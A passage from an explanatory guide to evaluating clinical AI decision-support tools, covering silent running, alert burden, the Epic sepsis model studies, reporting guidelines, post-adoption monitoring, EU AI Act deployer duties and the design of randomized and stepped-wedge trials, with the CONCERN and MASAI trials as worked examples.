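2. **Hide and record the output.** For each case, the software stores the score, the time, the version and the data the AI had at that moment.
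3. **Compare the output with decisions and outcomes.** The evaluator checks whether the AI was right, and whether it was right before the staff had already acted.
4. **Count the alerts each worker would have received.**
5. **Set the threshold**, which is the score at which the tool will alert someone. A threshold looks better on the data used to choose it than it will later, so the evaluator should check it on a further few weeks of cases.

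Silent running can reveal that a model fails completely on live cases. *The silent trial* describes a model for detecting obstructive hydronephrosis, kidney swelling caused by a blockage, in infants. The researchers measured its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition higher than one without it. An AUROC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. The model's AUROC fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50 on live cases. The researchers found that the infants' ages, the proportion of blockages on each side and the image format had all changed. After they corrected for these changes, the model's AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent tests.

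The comparison in step 3 is easiest when the outcome can be observed for every patient. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports six months of silent running at a London children's hospital. The model predicted the length of stay at each of 1,052 admissions, and the researchers could check each prediction once the child went home. The comparison is harder for sepsis, because if staff treat a patient so early that the patient never meets the formal criteria, a correct warning will count as a false alarm. Experts should therefore review a sample of the alerts and a sample of patients without alerts.

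The evaluator should also decide in advance whether anyone will look at the output while the patients are still in hospital. Someone who sees a warning about a patient in danger will have to intervene, and the test is then no longer silent for that patient. The length of the test depends on how common the condition is. A hospital that sees one case a week will need almost two years to collect 100.

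Many silent trials evaluate only the model's accuracy. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such trials from 2015 to 2025. Nearly all reported technical measures such as the AUROC, but far fewer checked the output against what clinicians at the site found to be true, and the reports included relatively little about the future users. There were no formal guidelines for such trials, but an international project called CANAIRI is preparing some, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026).

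### From sensitivity to alerts per shift

Suppose a hospital has 300 inpatients, and three of them (1%) develop sepsis during a 12-hour shift. A tool assesses each patient once per shift, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%.

- Correct alerts: 80% of 3 = 2.4
- False alerts: 10% of 297 = 29.7
- Total: 32.1 alerts per shift, of which 92.5% are false

On the ward in the first section, where one patient in ten had sepsis, only 53% of the alarms were false at the same sensitivity and specificity. The share is higher here because sepsis is rarer, so there are more patients without sepsis for each patient who has it.

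Whether 32 alerts are too many depends on who receives them. If 50 nurses share them, each nurse gets about two alerts every three shifts, and a correct one about every 21 shifts. If all the alerts go to one specialist sepsis nurse, that nurse gets one every 22 minutes. Checking them at ten minutes each takes more than five hours of the shift.

A higher threshold reduces the work but misses more patients. The evaluator can use the stored scores from silent running to try several thresholds on the same patients. The results might look like this.

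| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Alerts per shift | Share false | Checking time per shift | Cases missed in 100 shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 80% | 90% | 32.1 | 93% | 5.4 hours | 60 |
| Medium | 65% | 95% | 16.8 | 88% | 2.8 hours | 105 |
| High | 45% | 98% | 7.3 | 81% | 1.2 hours | 165 |

The low threshold misses the fewest cases only if staff respond to the alerts. If they act on half of the correct alerts at the low threshold, 40% of sepsis patients benefit from a response. If they act on 80% of the correct alerts at the medium threshold because it interrupts them less, 52% benefit. Silent running cannot show how staff will respond, so the threshold remains provisional until staff have used the tool.

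Many tools also calculate a new score every few minutes. If the hospital's tool did this every 15 minutes, and each flagged patient stayed above the low threshold for two hours, the 32 alerts would become about 257. Most hospitals would want to silence repeat alerts for a few hours after the first one. Silencing them reduces interruptions but doesn't change the proportion of flagged patients who turn out not to have sepsis.

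### What happened with the Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, an American supplier of electronic health records, released its sepsis model in 2018. The external evaluation mentioned in the first section came from University of Michigan researchers in 2021 and used the records of 27,697 patients, who had 38,455 hospital stays. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays (7%). The model's AUROC was 0.63. Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that this was substantially worse than Epic's own figure.

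At a threshold of 6, the model would have produced alerts in 6,971 stays and missed 1,709 (67%) of the sepsis cases. Clinicians had already recognized many of the cases it flagged, and only 183 of the flagged patients with sepsis had not received antibiotics promptly. Staff would have had to assess 38 flagged patients to find one whose treatment the alert might have sped up.

Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and had skipped the tuning that hospitals should do before using the model. It also said that the model would probably have identified those 183 patients in real use. However, Jercich noted that the threshold was within Epic's recommended range. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed more than 67% of cases. The threshold also cannot explain the low AUROC, which takes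 every threshold into account. Epic's point about the 183 patients is fairer, although the benefit would have depended on staff noticing those alerts among thousands of others.

Part of the disagreement was about the reference standard. One of the researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but it defined sepsis by billing codes, which they considered imprecise.

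#### Predictions that came too late

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, asked how much of the model's accuracy came from scores produced after clinicians already suspected sepsis. They used 77,582 stays at the same Michigan hospital and treated the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test that can indicate sepsis) as a sign of suspicion.

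| Scores included | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Share of flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only scores before the first sign of suspicion as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before clinicians suspected anything, the model did no better than chance. One reason is that it used antibiotic orders as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor had already decided to treat. The last row may slightly understate the model's usefulness, because doctors sometimes order a lactate test on a vague suspicion that an alert could strengthen. An evaluator of any alerting tool can make the same table from a silent run if the records show when staff first acted. In child welfare, the equivalent would be to leave out scores produced after a caseworker had arranged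 a home visit.

#### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It uses a different kind of algorithm, and hospitals can tune it on their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital and emergency department visits in four US health systems. The new version produced the live alerts while the old one ran silently, so the researchers could compare the two on the same patients.

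The new version was better at every site, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. Its AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians had ordered tests or antibiotics. When it caught a case, it typically did so 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the clinicians' first such order, depending on the site.

False alarms are still a problem. At thresholds that caught 60% of cases, between 74% and 87% of the flagged patients did not have sepsis. The burden looks heavier when each score is counted separately. At Michigan, staff would have had to handle 69 scores above the threshold for each one that came within four hours of the onset of sepsis. A hospital that plans to put patients on a watchlist can use the per-patient figure, but one that plans to interrupt a nurse for every score above the threshold needs the per-score figure.

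The threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss far more patients than it expected. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour if there is no blood count yet, so the researchers at Michigan excluded the 30% of sepsis cases that began in that hour. If we count those cases as missed, sensitivity falls from 60% to about 42%, although staff may recognize many patients who arrive already ill.

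The live alerts may have made the new version look better than it was. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff had ordered a culture and given antibiotics, and an alert can prompt a doctor to do both. The recorded rate of sepsis did not rise after the switch, which makes a large distortion less likely. They did not study whether patients were more likely to survive.

### First live use

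When the results from silent running are good enough, a small group of users can start to see the output, perhaps on one ward for a few weeks. DECIDE-AI, a 2022 guideline, lists what researchers should report about this stage in health care. It has 17 items specific to AI and ten general ones, which 151 experts from 18 countries helped to choose. The EQUATOR Network's register entry, *Reporting guideline for the early-stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*, lists no revision since 2022. For tools built on language models, researchers can also consult a separate guideline, *Reporting checklist for foundation and large language models in medical research (REFINE)* (2026).

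As the EQUATOR Network points out, a reporting guideline does not tell researchers how to design a study, and a badly designed one could report every item. But anything researchers will have to report they must first record, so DECIDE-AI is a good basis for deciding what to log. It would work for a court or a child-welfare office with few changes. For each case, the log should contain:

- what the AI advised, when the advice appeared and which version produced it
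- whether the user opened it
- what the user decided, and why, if they departed from the advice
- any malfunction, delay or missing data

#### What DECIDE-AI asks about human factors

Human factors research studies how people and equipment affect each other's performance. Under DECIDE-AI, researchers should report which human factors methods they used, in which situations and with which users. They should also report how easy the tool was to use, measured by a recognized standard, and the learning curve, meaning how users' performance changed with experience. The learning curve helps researchers decide when to begin a trial, because a trial that starts while users are still learning will underestimate the tool.

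Other items cover how the researchers chose and trained users, whether users followed the tool's intended use, how the workflow changed, and how often and why users rejected the advice. The experts agreed that users, like patients, are study participants. They left out trust and the interpretability of the AI's output because they knew of no generally accepted way to measure either. They made a control group optional because studies at this stage are usually too small to show whether the tool is effective.

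Answering these questions requires more than logs. A log may show that a nurse closed an alert after four seconds, but an observer on the ward can see that the nurse had just come from the patient's bed and already knew the answer. The observer can also notice alerts that one person reads out to another, which the log will record under the wrong user.

#### Safety review and criteria for stopping

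Reviewers who do not use the tool should examine every case of harm, every case where someone followed wrong advice, and a random sample of the rest. The random sample matters because people report only the problems they notice. DECIDE-AI also covers indirect harm, such as when a patient waits longer because the nurse is checking a false alarm elsewhere.

A small study can miss rare harms. If no serious harm occurs in n cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). A hundred cases without serious harm are compatible with a rate of 3%, and lowering the limit to 0.1% would take 3,000 such cases.

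The evaluator should write down the criteria for stopping before the first day, when nobody has an interest in explaining a bad result away. For the hospital with 300 inpatients, they might be:

- **Switch the tool off at once** if it shows advice for the wrong patient, or if reviewers judge that its advice probably contributed to a serious injury.
- **Pause and investigate** if alerts exceed the silent-running average by half for three days, if more than 5% of scores lack important data, or if staff say they cannot keep up.

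Someone on every shift, including at night, must have the authority to switch the tool off, and staff must know how to work without it.

#### Which changes to allow

The DECIDE-AI experts disagreed about changing a tool during an evaluation. In a large comparative trial, a change can make the results impossible to interpret. At this early stage the aim is to improve the tool, so the guideline accepts changes as long as researchers report when and why they made each one, and what happened to the results afterwards.

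It makes sense to treat changes to the display differently from changes to the model. The team can reword an alert or send it to someone else during live use and observe what happens. It should check a new threshold on the stored scores first, and return a retrained model to silent running. Before a field trial begins, the team should stop making changes unless the trial's plan provides for them.

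### Monitoring after adoption

A tool can get worse without anyone changing it. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the first version of Epic's model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. A tool that used to work well might therefore stop doing so after a hospital opens a cancer ward. Changes in equipment or record-keeping can have the same effect, as the new image format did in the kidney study.

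The simplest warning sign is an unusual number of alerts. At 32.1 per shift, the example hospital would expect about 449 a week. If alerts occurred independently, the weekly total would nearly always stay within three standard deviations of that, or between about 386 and 513. Real alerts cluster, as during a flu outbreak, so it is better to base the limits on how much the weekly totals varied during silent running. The evaluator should also track missing data and the mix of patients, since both can change before anyone knows the outcomes.

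Accuracy is harder to monitor once staff act on the advice. Suppose a tool flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would develop sepsis without treatment. If staff prevent sepsis in 15 of those 40, the share of alerts that appear correct falls from 40% to 25%, even though the tool is helping. Accuracy can also appear too high when an alert prompts the tests and treatment that later count as proof of sepsis. Having experts regularly review a random sample of cases without seeing the alerts can reduce both errors.

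Monitoring should also cover the users. People may stop opening the tool after the first months, and new staff may never have had the training. When 93% of alerts are false, a low or falling response rate does not prove carelessness, so the evaluator should calculate the rate separately for correct and false alerts. If both rates have fallen, people have probably stopped reading the alerts, and a higher threshold may help. If only the response to false alerts has fallen, staff are using the tool better than before. They may still be losing the skill to work without it, which response rates do not measure.

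We know little about how well organizations do any of this. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of research on AI tools in clinical use, found many publications calling for clear ownership, reporting channels and rules for retiring a model, but limited direct evidence of how organizations monitor, adapt and retire models in practice.

### When a new version makes an old evaluation void

The Michigan results from 2021 are of almost no use for judging the second version of Epic's model, which has a different algorithm and different inputs. They were still relevant to the more than 100 organizations that, according to Wong and colleagues, were using the first version in August 2025. Even results for the second version do not fully apply elsewhere, because each of the four health systems had tuned it on its own patients, and the researchers could not say how it would perform without tuning.

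Suppliers of tools built on language models may update the underlying model every few months and may not tell the hospital. Contracts should require notice of updates, and the log should record the model version used in each case. The evaluator can also rerun a fixed set of test cases after each update.

The total score on those cases is not enough. Suppose the old version was right on 900 of 1,000 cases and the new one is right on 920, because it corrects 60 old errors and makes 40 new ones. Staff may have learned to trust the old version on the kind of case the new one now gets wrong, so their decisions could get worse until they adjust.

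After an update, repeating the tests that the change could affect is more practical than running a new trial. If every update required a new trial, researchers would only have results for versions no longer in use.

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Wording or layout of the advice | Observation of users, and a simulator test if the advice is now much more prominent |
| Threshold | Alert counts from stored scores, then response rates in live use |
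| Retrained or replaced model | Silent running alongside the old version, a case-by-case comparison, then a short period of limited live use |
| New kind of user, patient or decision | The whole sequence, starting with field research |

A trial of an earlier version remains useful evidence about the later steps, such as whether faster antibiotics help patients, but it doesn't show how often the new model's advice is right or how people respond to it. Even a large gain in accuracy does not justify relying on the old trial if the new model's errors are more serious or harder to spot.

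### Sharing records of use across organizations

A hospital cannot tell from its own logs whether other hospitals have the same problems. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) proposes a shared system, the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME). It argues that model tests are easy to compare but leave out how people use the tools, while local studies describe use in detail but are hard to compare.

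FRAME has two main parts. In the "testing sandbox", thousands of people work remotely through realistic tasks with commercial AI systems, using or ignoring the AI as they like. The software logs whether they use the AI, how many steps they take, and whether they override its recommendations or go back to their old way of working. Participants also describe what happened, including when they became confused or gave up. Automated scripts run the same tasks without people, so researchers can see how far real use departs from the model's performance under controlled conditions. The "metrics hub" then turns the records into indicators that organizations can compare, such as rates of use, rework and over-reliance.

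This would be a clear improvement on collecting only accuracy scores. Recording non-use is especially valuable, because a study that counts only completed interactions misses everyone who gave up. But the records come from volunteers doing set tasks, with substitutes for dangerous ones, so FRAME is closer to a very large laboratory study than to monitoring at work. It cannot show that nurses on a particular ward have stopped answering alerts. Schwartz and Waters describe a plan and do not yet report results. Hospitals or courts could still use the same categories in their own live logs, which would make their records easier to compare.

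### What EU law will require

The EU's AI Act sets duties for deployers, the organizations that use high-risk AI systems. According to the European Commission's summary in *Article 26*, deployers must follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and manage the data they put into it. They must keep logs for at least six months and report risks and serious incidents to the provider and the authorities. They must also tell workers when they introduce such a system in the workplace, and tell people when it helps make decisions about them. Public authorities must register their use of these systems.

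These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July postponed them. According to Leaseurope, a trade association, the rules for high-risk systems will now apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to those embedded in products from 2 August 2028. Providers, the companies that supply the systems, will also need a plan for monitoring them after sale. The European Commission must publish guidance and a template for this plan by 2 September 2027, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* explains.

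Six months of logs won't be enough for many evaluations. If a court wants to know whether defendants were rearrested within two years, it has to keep its records of the AI's advice for at least that long.

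## Running a randomized trial in live work

If the first period of live use brings no serious problems, the evaluator can start a randomized trial. The first decision is what to randomize.

### Case, worker, team or site

| Unit | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Case (each patient, defendant or family) | Needs the fewest cases, because the same staff handle both groups | Staff carry habits from cases with AI over to cases without it |
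| Worker | Each person works in one way throughout, as they would after adoption | Colleagues overhear the advice or ask about it |
| Team or ward | People who share a room also share a condition | Patients and staff move between wards |
| Site | The two groups have little contact | A handful of sites can differ a lot by chance |

Contamination occurs when the tool affects cases in the control group. Suppose a doctor sees a sepsis score for a random half of their patients. After a month they have noticed which combinations of readings lead to a high score, and they start checking for those in the other half too. Both groups improve, so the trial underestimates the benefit. The trial can also overestimate the benefit if the doctor comes to depend on the score and makes worse decisions without it.

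Randomizing workers avoids this, but a nurse in the AI group can still influence a control nurse's cases by reading an alert aloud at a shared desk. The groups can also affect each other through scarce resources. If alerts send patients in the AI group to the last free intensive care beds, patients in the control group may have to wait, and part of the difference between the groups will come from harm to the control group. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) recommends randomizing whole groups or sites when staff influence each other or compete for resources.

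They also reviewed 274 trials of algorithm-assisted decisions published since January 2023. Researchers randomized the decision-makers in 189 of them, individual decisions in 52, and whole groups of decision-makers in 11. Most of the rest were before-and-after comparisons with no randomization. Only 68 of the 274 took place in real work.

Researchers have used both common designs in high-stakes settings. In a pretrial-release experiment, they randomized one judge's cases. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomized clinical officers at 16 Kenyan facilities.

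### How many cases the trial needs

Suppose a network of clinics wants to know whether an AI tool reduces bad outcomes, such as an emergency admission within two weeks, from 2.0% of visits to 1.5%. If the evaluator randomizes individual patients, the number needed in each arm (each group of the trial) is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates of bad outcomes. The value 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real.

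n = 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0148) ÷ 0.000025 ≈ 10,800

If the evaluator randomizes clinicians instead, the trial needs more patients. Patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes, so the ninetieth patient adds less information than the first. The intracluster correlation (ICC) measures this similarity. It is the share of all the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between clinicians. The design effect is the factor by which the sample must grow, where m is the number of cases per clinician:

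Design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

With 90 cases per clinician and an ICC of 0.01, the design effect is 1 + 89 × 0.01 = 1.89. Each arm then needs 10,800 × 1.89, or about 20,400, cases from 227 clinicians.

An evaluator who can't recruit that many clinicians may hope to run the trial for longer. This helps much less than one might expect.

| Cases per clinician | Design effect | Cases per arm | Clinicians per arm |
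|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 1.89 | 20,400 | 227 |
| 180 | 2.79 | 30,100 | 168 |
| 900 | 9.99 | 107,900 | 120 |

Even with unlimited cases, the trial would need 10,800 × 0.01 = 108 clinicians per arm. A trial with 20 clinicians cannot detect this improvement no matter how long it runs, unless the ICC is much smaller.

The ICC is therefore worth estimating from the clinics' own past records. With a 2% rate of bad outcomes, even an ICC of 0.01 means that clinicians' underlying rates vary substantially, with a standard deviation of about 1.4 percentage points. If clinicians are more alike and the ICC is 0.002, about 12,700 cases per arm are enough.

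These figures also help in choosing whether to randomize patients or clinicians. Without contamination, randomizing patients takes fewer patients, at 10,800 per arm. If contamination halves the difference between the groups, from 0.5 to 0.25 percentage points, the trial needs about 46,000 patients per arm to detect it, more than twice as many as when it randomizes clinicians. In this example, randomizing clinicians takes fewer patients once contamination removes about a quarter of the effect. It also gives a less biased estimate, since adding patients makes a diluted effect easier to detect but doesn't correct its size.

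### Staggered rollouts

Many organizations can't install a tool everywhere at once, or their staff object to a trial in which some of them never get it. In a staggered rollout, also called a stepped-wedge trial, every ward starts without the tool and receives it at a randomly chosen time. This is much better than comparing a hospital before and after the tool arrives, because other events at the same time can badly distort that comparison. Bonnici, Gerry and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of the effects of implementing an electronic early warning score system*, chose a staggered design because most earlier studies of such systems were before-and-after comparisons.

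Changes over time can still distort the results of a staggered rollout, because most cases with the tool come late in the trial and most cases without it come early. Suppose two of ten wards have the tool in the first half of a trial and eight have it in the second half. A new virus doubles the death rate without the tool from 2% to 4%, and the tool reduces deaths by 15% in both halves. Over the whole trial, 3.1% of patients die with the tool and 2.4% without it, so the tool appears to increase deaths. To avoid this error, the evaluator has to compare wards with and without the tool in the same period.

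A trial's result can depend heavily on this adjustment. Critical Care Reviews, which summarizes intensive care trials, describes a staggered rollout of electronic sepsis screening during the COVID-19 pandemic. Within 90 days, 3.2% of patients with screening and 3.1% of those without it died in hospital. After adjustment, patients with screening were 15% less likely to die (risk ratio 0.85, 95% confidence interval 0.77 to 0.93). The adjusted figure may well be right, but the apparent benefit comes entirely from the adjustment. The researchers also had to lengthen two periods and drop some data from wards that had become intensive care units. Readers of such a trial need to see the results for each period.

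### When people change during the trial

Over time, people may learn to use a tool well, stop questioning it or stop reading it. Wang and Baiocchi found that only 51 of the 274 trials (19%) examined such changes, although every trial included people who used the AI more than once. The figure is approximate because an AI tool did the searching and the first classification, and the one human reviewer changed 36 of its classifications on this point.

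Wang and Baiocchi propose measuring four effects. To define them, let Yₜ(past, now) be the average outcome on people's t-th case. "Past" is 1 if they had the AI on every earlier case and 0 if they never had it, and "now" is 1 if they have it on this case and 0 if they don't. Suppose that people who have never used the AI are right in 80% of cases without it and in 86% of first cases with it. People who have always had it are right in 83% of cases with it and in 76% of first cases without it.

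| Effect | Formula | Plain reading | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | τₜ = Yₜ(1,1) − Yₜ(0,0) | What changes if people always have the AI instead of never | 83 − 80 = +3 |
| Immediate | δₜ = Yₜ(0,1) − Yₜ(0,0) | What the AI does for someone who gets it for the first time | 86 − 80 = +6 |
| Habituation | Δₜ = Yₜ(1,1) − Yₜ(0,1) | What long use adds to that first effect or takes away from it | 83 − 86 = −3 |
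| Skilling | λₜ = Yₜ(1,0) − Yₜ(0,0) | How people work without the AI after long use, compared with people who never had it | 76 − 80 = −4 |

The global effect is always the sum of the immediate effect and the habituation effect. Most trials are designed to measure only the global effect, and a manager who saw only the +3 in this example would conclude that the tool helps a little. The other figures suggest that the tool could help twice as much if the hospital prevented the decline, and that staff would struggle if the software failed.

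A negative immediate effect with positive habituation suggests that people need practice, which they can get in training before they use the tool on real cases. If the immediate effect is positive and habituation is negative, people may have begun to accept or ignore everything the tool produces. Outcome figures can't show which, so Wang and Baiocchi recommend follow-up interviews.

The example also shows how randomizing cases can overstate the AI's effect. If experienced users had the AI for a random half of their cases, the trial would compare roughly 83% with roughly 76%. The estimated gain would be about 7 points, when the true global effect is 3.

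Wang and Baiocchi worked out the error for simpler situations in which people lose no skill. In one, people agree with the AI more often as they use it more. Suppose that the AI is right 90% of the time, that constant use would eventually raise agreement by 20 percentage points, and that people have the AI for half of their cases. In the long run, a trial that randomizes cases underestimates the benefit by 0.5 × (2 × 0.9 − 1) × 0.2 = 0.08, or 8 percentage points. Growing automation bias makes the tool look worse than it is here because following an AI that is right 90% of the time is usually a good idea, and people who have it for only half of their cases are slower to start following it. If people instead learn to ignore the AI because of its mistakes, the trial overestimates the benefit.

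#### The double wedge

To measure all four effects, Wang and Baiocchi add staggered endings to the staggered starts. They call this a stepped double wedge. With four periods, it has eight groups of staff:

| Group | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | AI | AI | AI | AI |
| Stop in 4 | AI | AI | AI | – |
| Stop in 3 | AI | AI | – | – |
| Stop in 2 | AI | – | – | – |
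| Start in 2 | – | AI | AI | AI |
| Start in 3 | – | – | AI | AI |
| Start in 4 | – | – | – | AI |
| Never | – | – | – | – |

In period 3, "Always" and "Stop in 4" have had the AI throughout, while "Never" and "Start in 4" have not had it yet. Comparing these two sets gives the global effect. "Start in 3" is using the AI for the first time, and "Stop in 3" has just lost it, so the evaluator can calculate the other three effects from the same period. Changes over time, such as a flu outbreak, affect all the groups alike.

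The double wedge is less precise because, if the groups were equal in size, only a quarter of the staff would contribute to the estimate of the global effect in the last period. Wang and Baiocchi give formulas for choosing group sizes that limit the largest likely error. They also simulated growing automation bias. The double wedge estimated the global effect more accurately than randomizing cases once the trial had about 175 decision-makers if the bias was strong, or about 3,700 if it was weak. Both numbers are well above the median of 89 decision-makers in the trials they reviewed.

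A small hospital would usually do better to randomize clinicians and keep most of them in their assigned condition throughout. It could still learn something about the other effects by switching a few clinicians in each group to another condition near the end. At a hospital of any size, the design assumes that the software stays the same during the trial and that colleagues do not influence each other. Colleagues on the same ward often will influence each other, and assigning whole wards to the eight groups would require a great many wards.

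### Did colonoscopists lose skill?

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence of a negative skilling effect. Four Polish centres had introduced AI that marks possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. The rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

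A drop of this size would matter to patients, but the design can't show that AI caused it. The skilling effect is the difference, at the same moment, between people who have lost the AI and people who never had it. Budzyń and colleagues compared the same centres at two times, so anything else that changed in between, such as the mix of patients or the workload, is part of the result. The study included no similar centres without AI for comparison. If the rate at such centres had fallen from 28% to 25% over the same months, about half of the decline would have had another cause.

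Wang and Baiocchi still call the evidence on deskilling nascent. The later work they cite is a 2026 paper by Liu and colleagues, *AI assistance reduces persistence and hurts independent performance*, whose title suggests a similar loss. The double wedge would give better evidence on deskilling in colonoscopy, because researchers could compare doctors who stop using AI with their colleagues in the same month.

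### CONCERN: deaths and length of stay

Few trials of decision support have had enough patients to measure an effect on deaths. *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) reports one that did, and a journal published the final version in April 2025. CONCERN estimates how worried nurses are about a patient from the way they keep records. A nurse who checks vital signs every two hours when the rules require every six, or who holds back a scheduled drug, has probably noticed something worrying. Each hour, the software turns such patterns into a green, yellow or red icon on the patient list, which nurses and doctors can see.

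The researchers randomly assigned 74 wards and intensive care units in four US hospitals, 37 to each arm, for a year. The analysis covered 60,893 hospital stays.

| | With the score | Usual care | Adjusted ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital stays | 33,024 | 27,869 | |
| Deaths | 181 | 265 | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.78) |
| Average stay | 6.6 days | 7.2 days | 0.91 (0.90 to 0.93) |
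| Sepsis | 1,461 | 1,578 | 0.93 (0.86 to 0.99) |
| Unplanned transfers to intensive care | 505 | 377 | 1.25 (1.09 to 1.43) |

Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* highlighted a fall of over 35% in the risk of death. In absolute terms, NEJM Journal Watch calculated that deaths fell from 0.95% to 0.55% of stays, or one fewer for every 250 patients. The researchers also reported that stays were 11.2% shorter, but their ratio of 0.914 means a reduction of 8.6%. Cardiac arrests and readmissions did not differ clearly between groups.

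The choice of outcome mattered. Many studies count an unplanned transfer to intensive care as a sign of failure, and an evaluator who had used it as the primary measure would have concluded that CONCERN was harmful. Since deaths fell at the same time, the more natural reading of the rise in transfers is that staff acted sooner.

However, this is harder to judge because of how Rossetti and colleagues counted deaths. Their analysis stopped at the first event in each stay. In both arms, the reported deaths, cardiac arrests, sepsis cases, transfers and live discharges add up to the number of stays. A patient who moved to intensive care and died there a week later would therefore count as a transfer, not a death. A tool that sent more dying patients to intensive care would lower the death count even if it saved nobody. This probably does not explain the whole result, because the extra transfers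 amount to about 0.18% of stays and the gap in deaths is 0.40%. A count of all deaths in hospital, including those after a transfer or another event, would settle the question.

Patients also moved between wards with and without the score, so often that the researchers dropped their plan to analyse whole wards. For most outcomes, they assigned an event to the ward where the patient had spent most of that 12-hour shift. This is reasonable, but if a warning on one ward prevents a death that would have happened on a ward without the score, the benefit is counted in the wrong arm.

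### MASAI: detection first, missed cancers later

The Swedish MASAI trial of breast cancer screening randomized individual cases. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports that the trial assigned 105,934 women in a 1:1 ratio to screening with or without AI and excluded 19 of them from the analysis.

In standard Swedish screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes how the software in the AI group sent low- and intermediate-risk images to one radiologist and high-risk images to two, and also supported the radiologists' decisions. The trial therefore tested the sorting and the decision support together, and it can't separate their effects.

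The researchers released the results in stages, starting with a safety analysis of 80,033 women. Radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.1 in the control group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (*Augmentation or erosion?* gives a p-value of .052). The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that in the full trial, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the control group, a ratio of 1.29 (95% confidence interval 1.09 to 1.51), and that the AI group needed 44.2% fewer readings.

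A saving of 44% is a strong result for a service that is short of radiologists. The higher detection rate is harder to interpret, because some cancers found at screening grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm. The researchers therefore also counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. Interval cancers include those that the radiologists missed, and counting them takes about two years.

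*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). AI-supported screening was therefore noninferior, but the trial did not show that it was better, because the confidence interval includes an increase of up to 18%. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

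The difference in sensitivity partly repeats the detection result, so it is not clear evidence of benefit. The trial calculated sensitivity as the number of cancers found at screening divided by the sum of those and the interval cancers, so finding more harmless cancers would also raise it. In the AI group, radiologists found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening, but there were only 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. Some of the remaining extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, and finding them earlier may help. Others might never have caused harm. Only longer follow-up can show how many there were of each.

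CONCERN could use deaths as a primary outcome because the patients were already in hospital and the relevant deaths would happen within days. A breast screening trial that waited for deaths would take many years, and the software would be obsolete by the end. It makes sense that MASAI looked first at detection and workload, to check that the new procedure was safe to continue, and then at the closest measure to deaths that it could record in a reasonable time.

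### What CONSORT-AI asks authors to report

CONSORT is the standard checklist for reporting randomized trials, and CONSORT-AI is a 2020 extension for trials of AI. *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* (Rossetti, 2024) includes a completed version for CONCERN. The extension asks authors to report:

- what the AI is for, who will use it and where it fits into the work
- which version they tested, and whether others can get access to it
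- how they obtained and selected the input data, which data they excluded, and what they did when data were poor or missing
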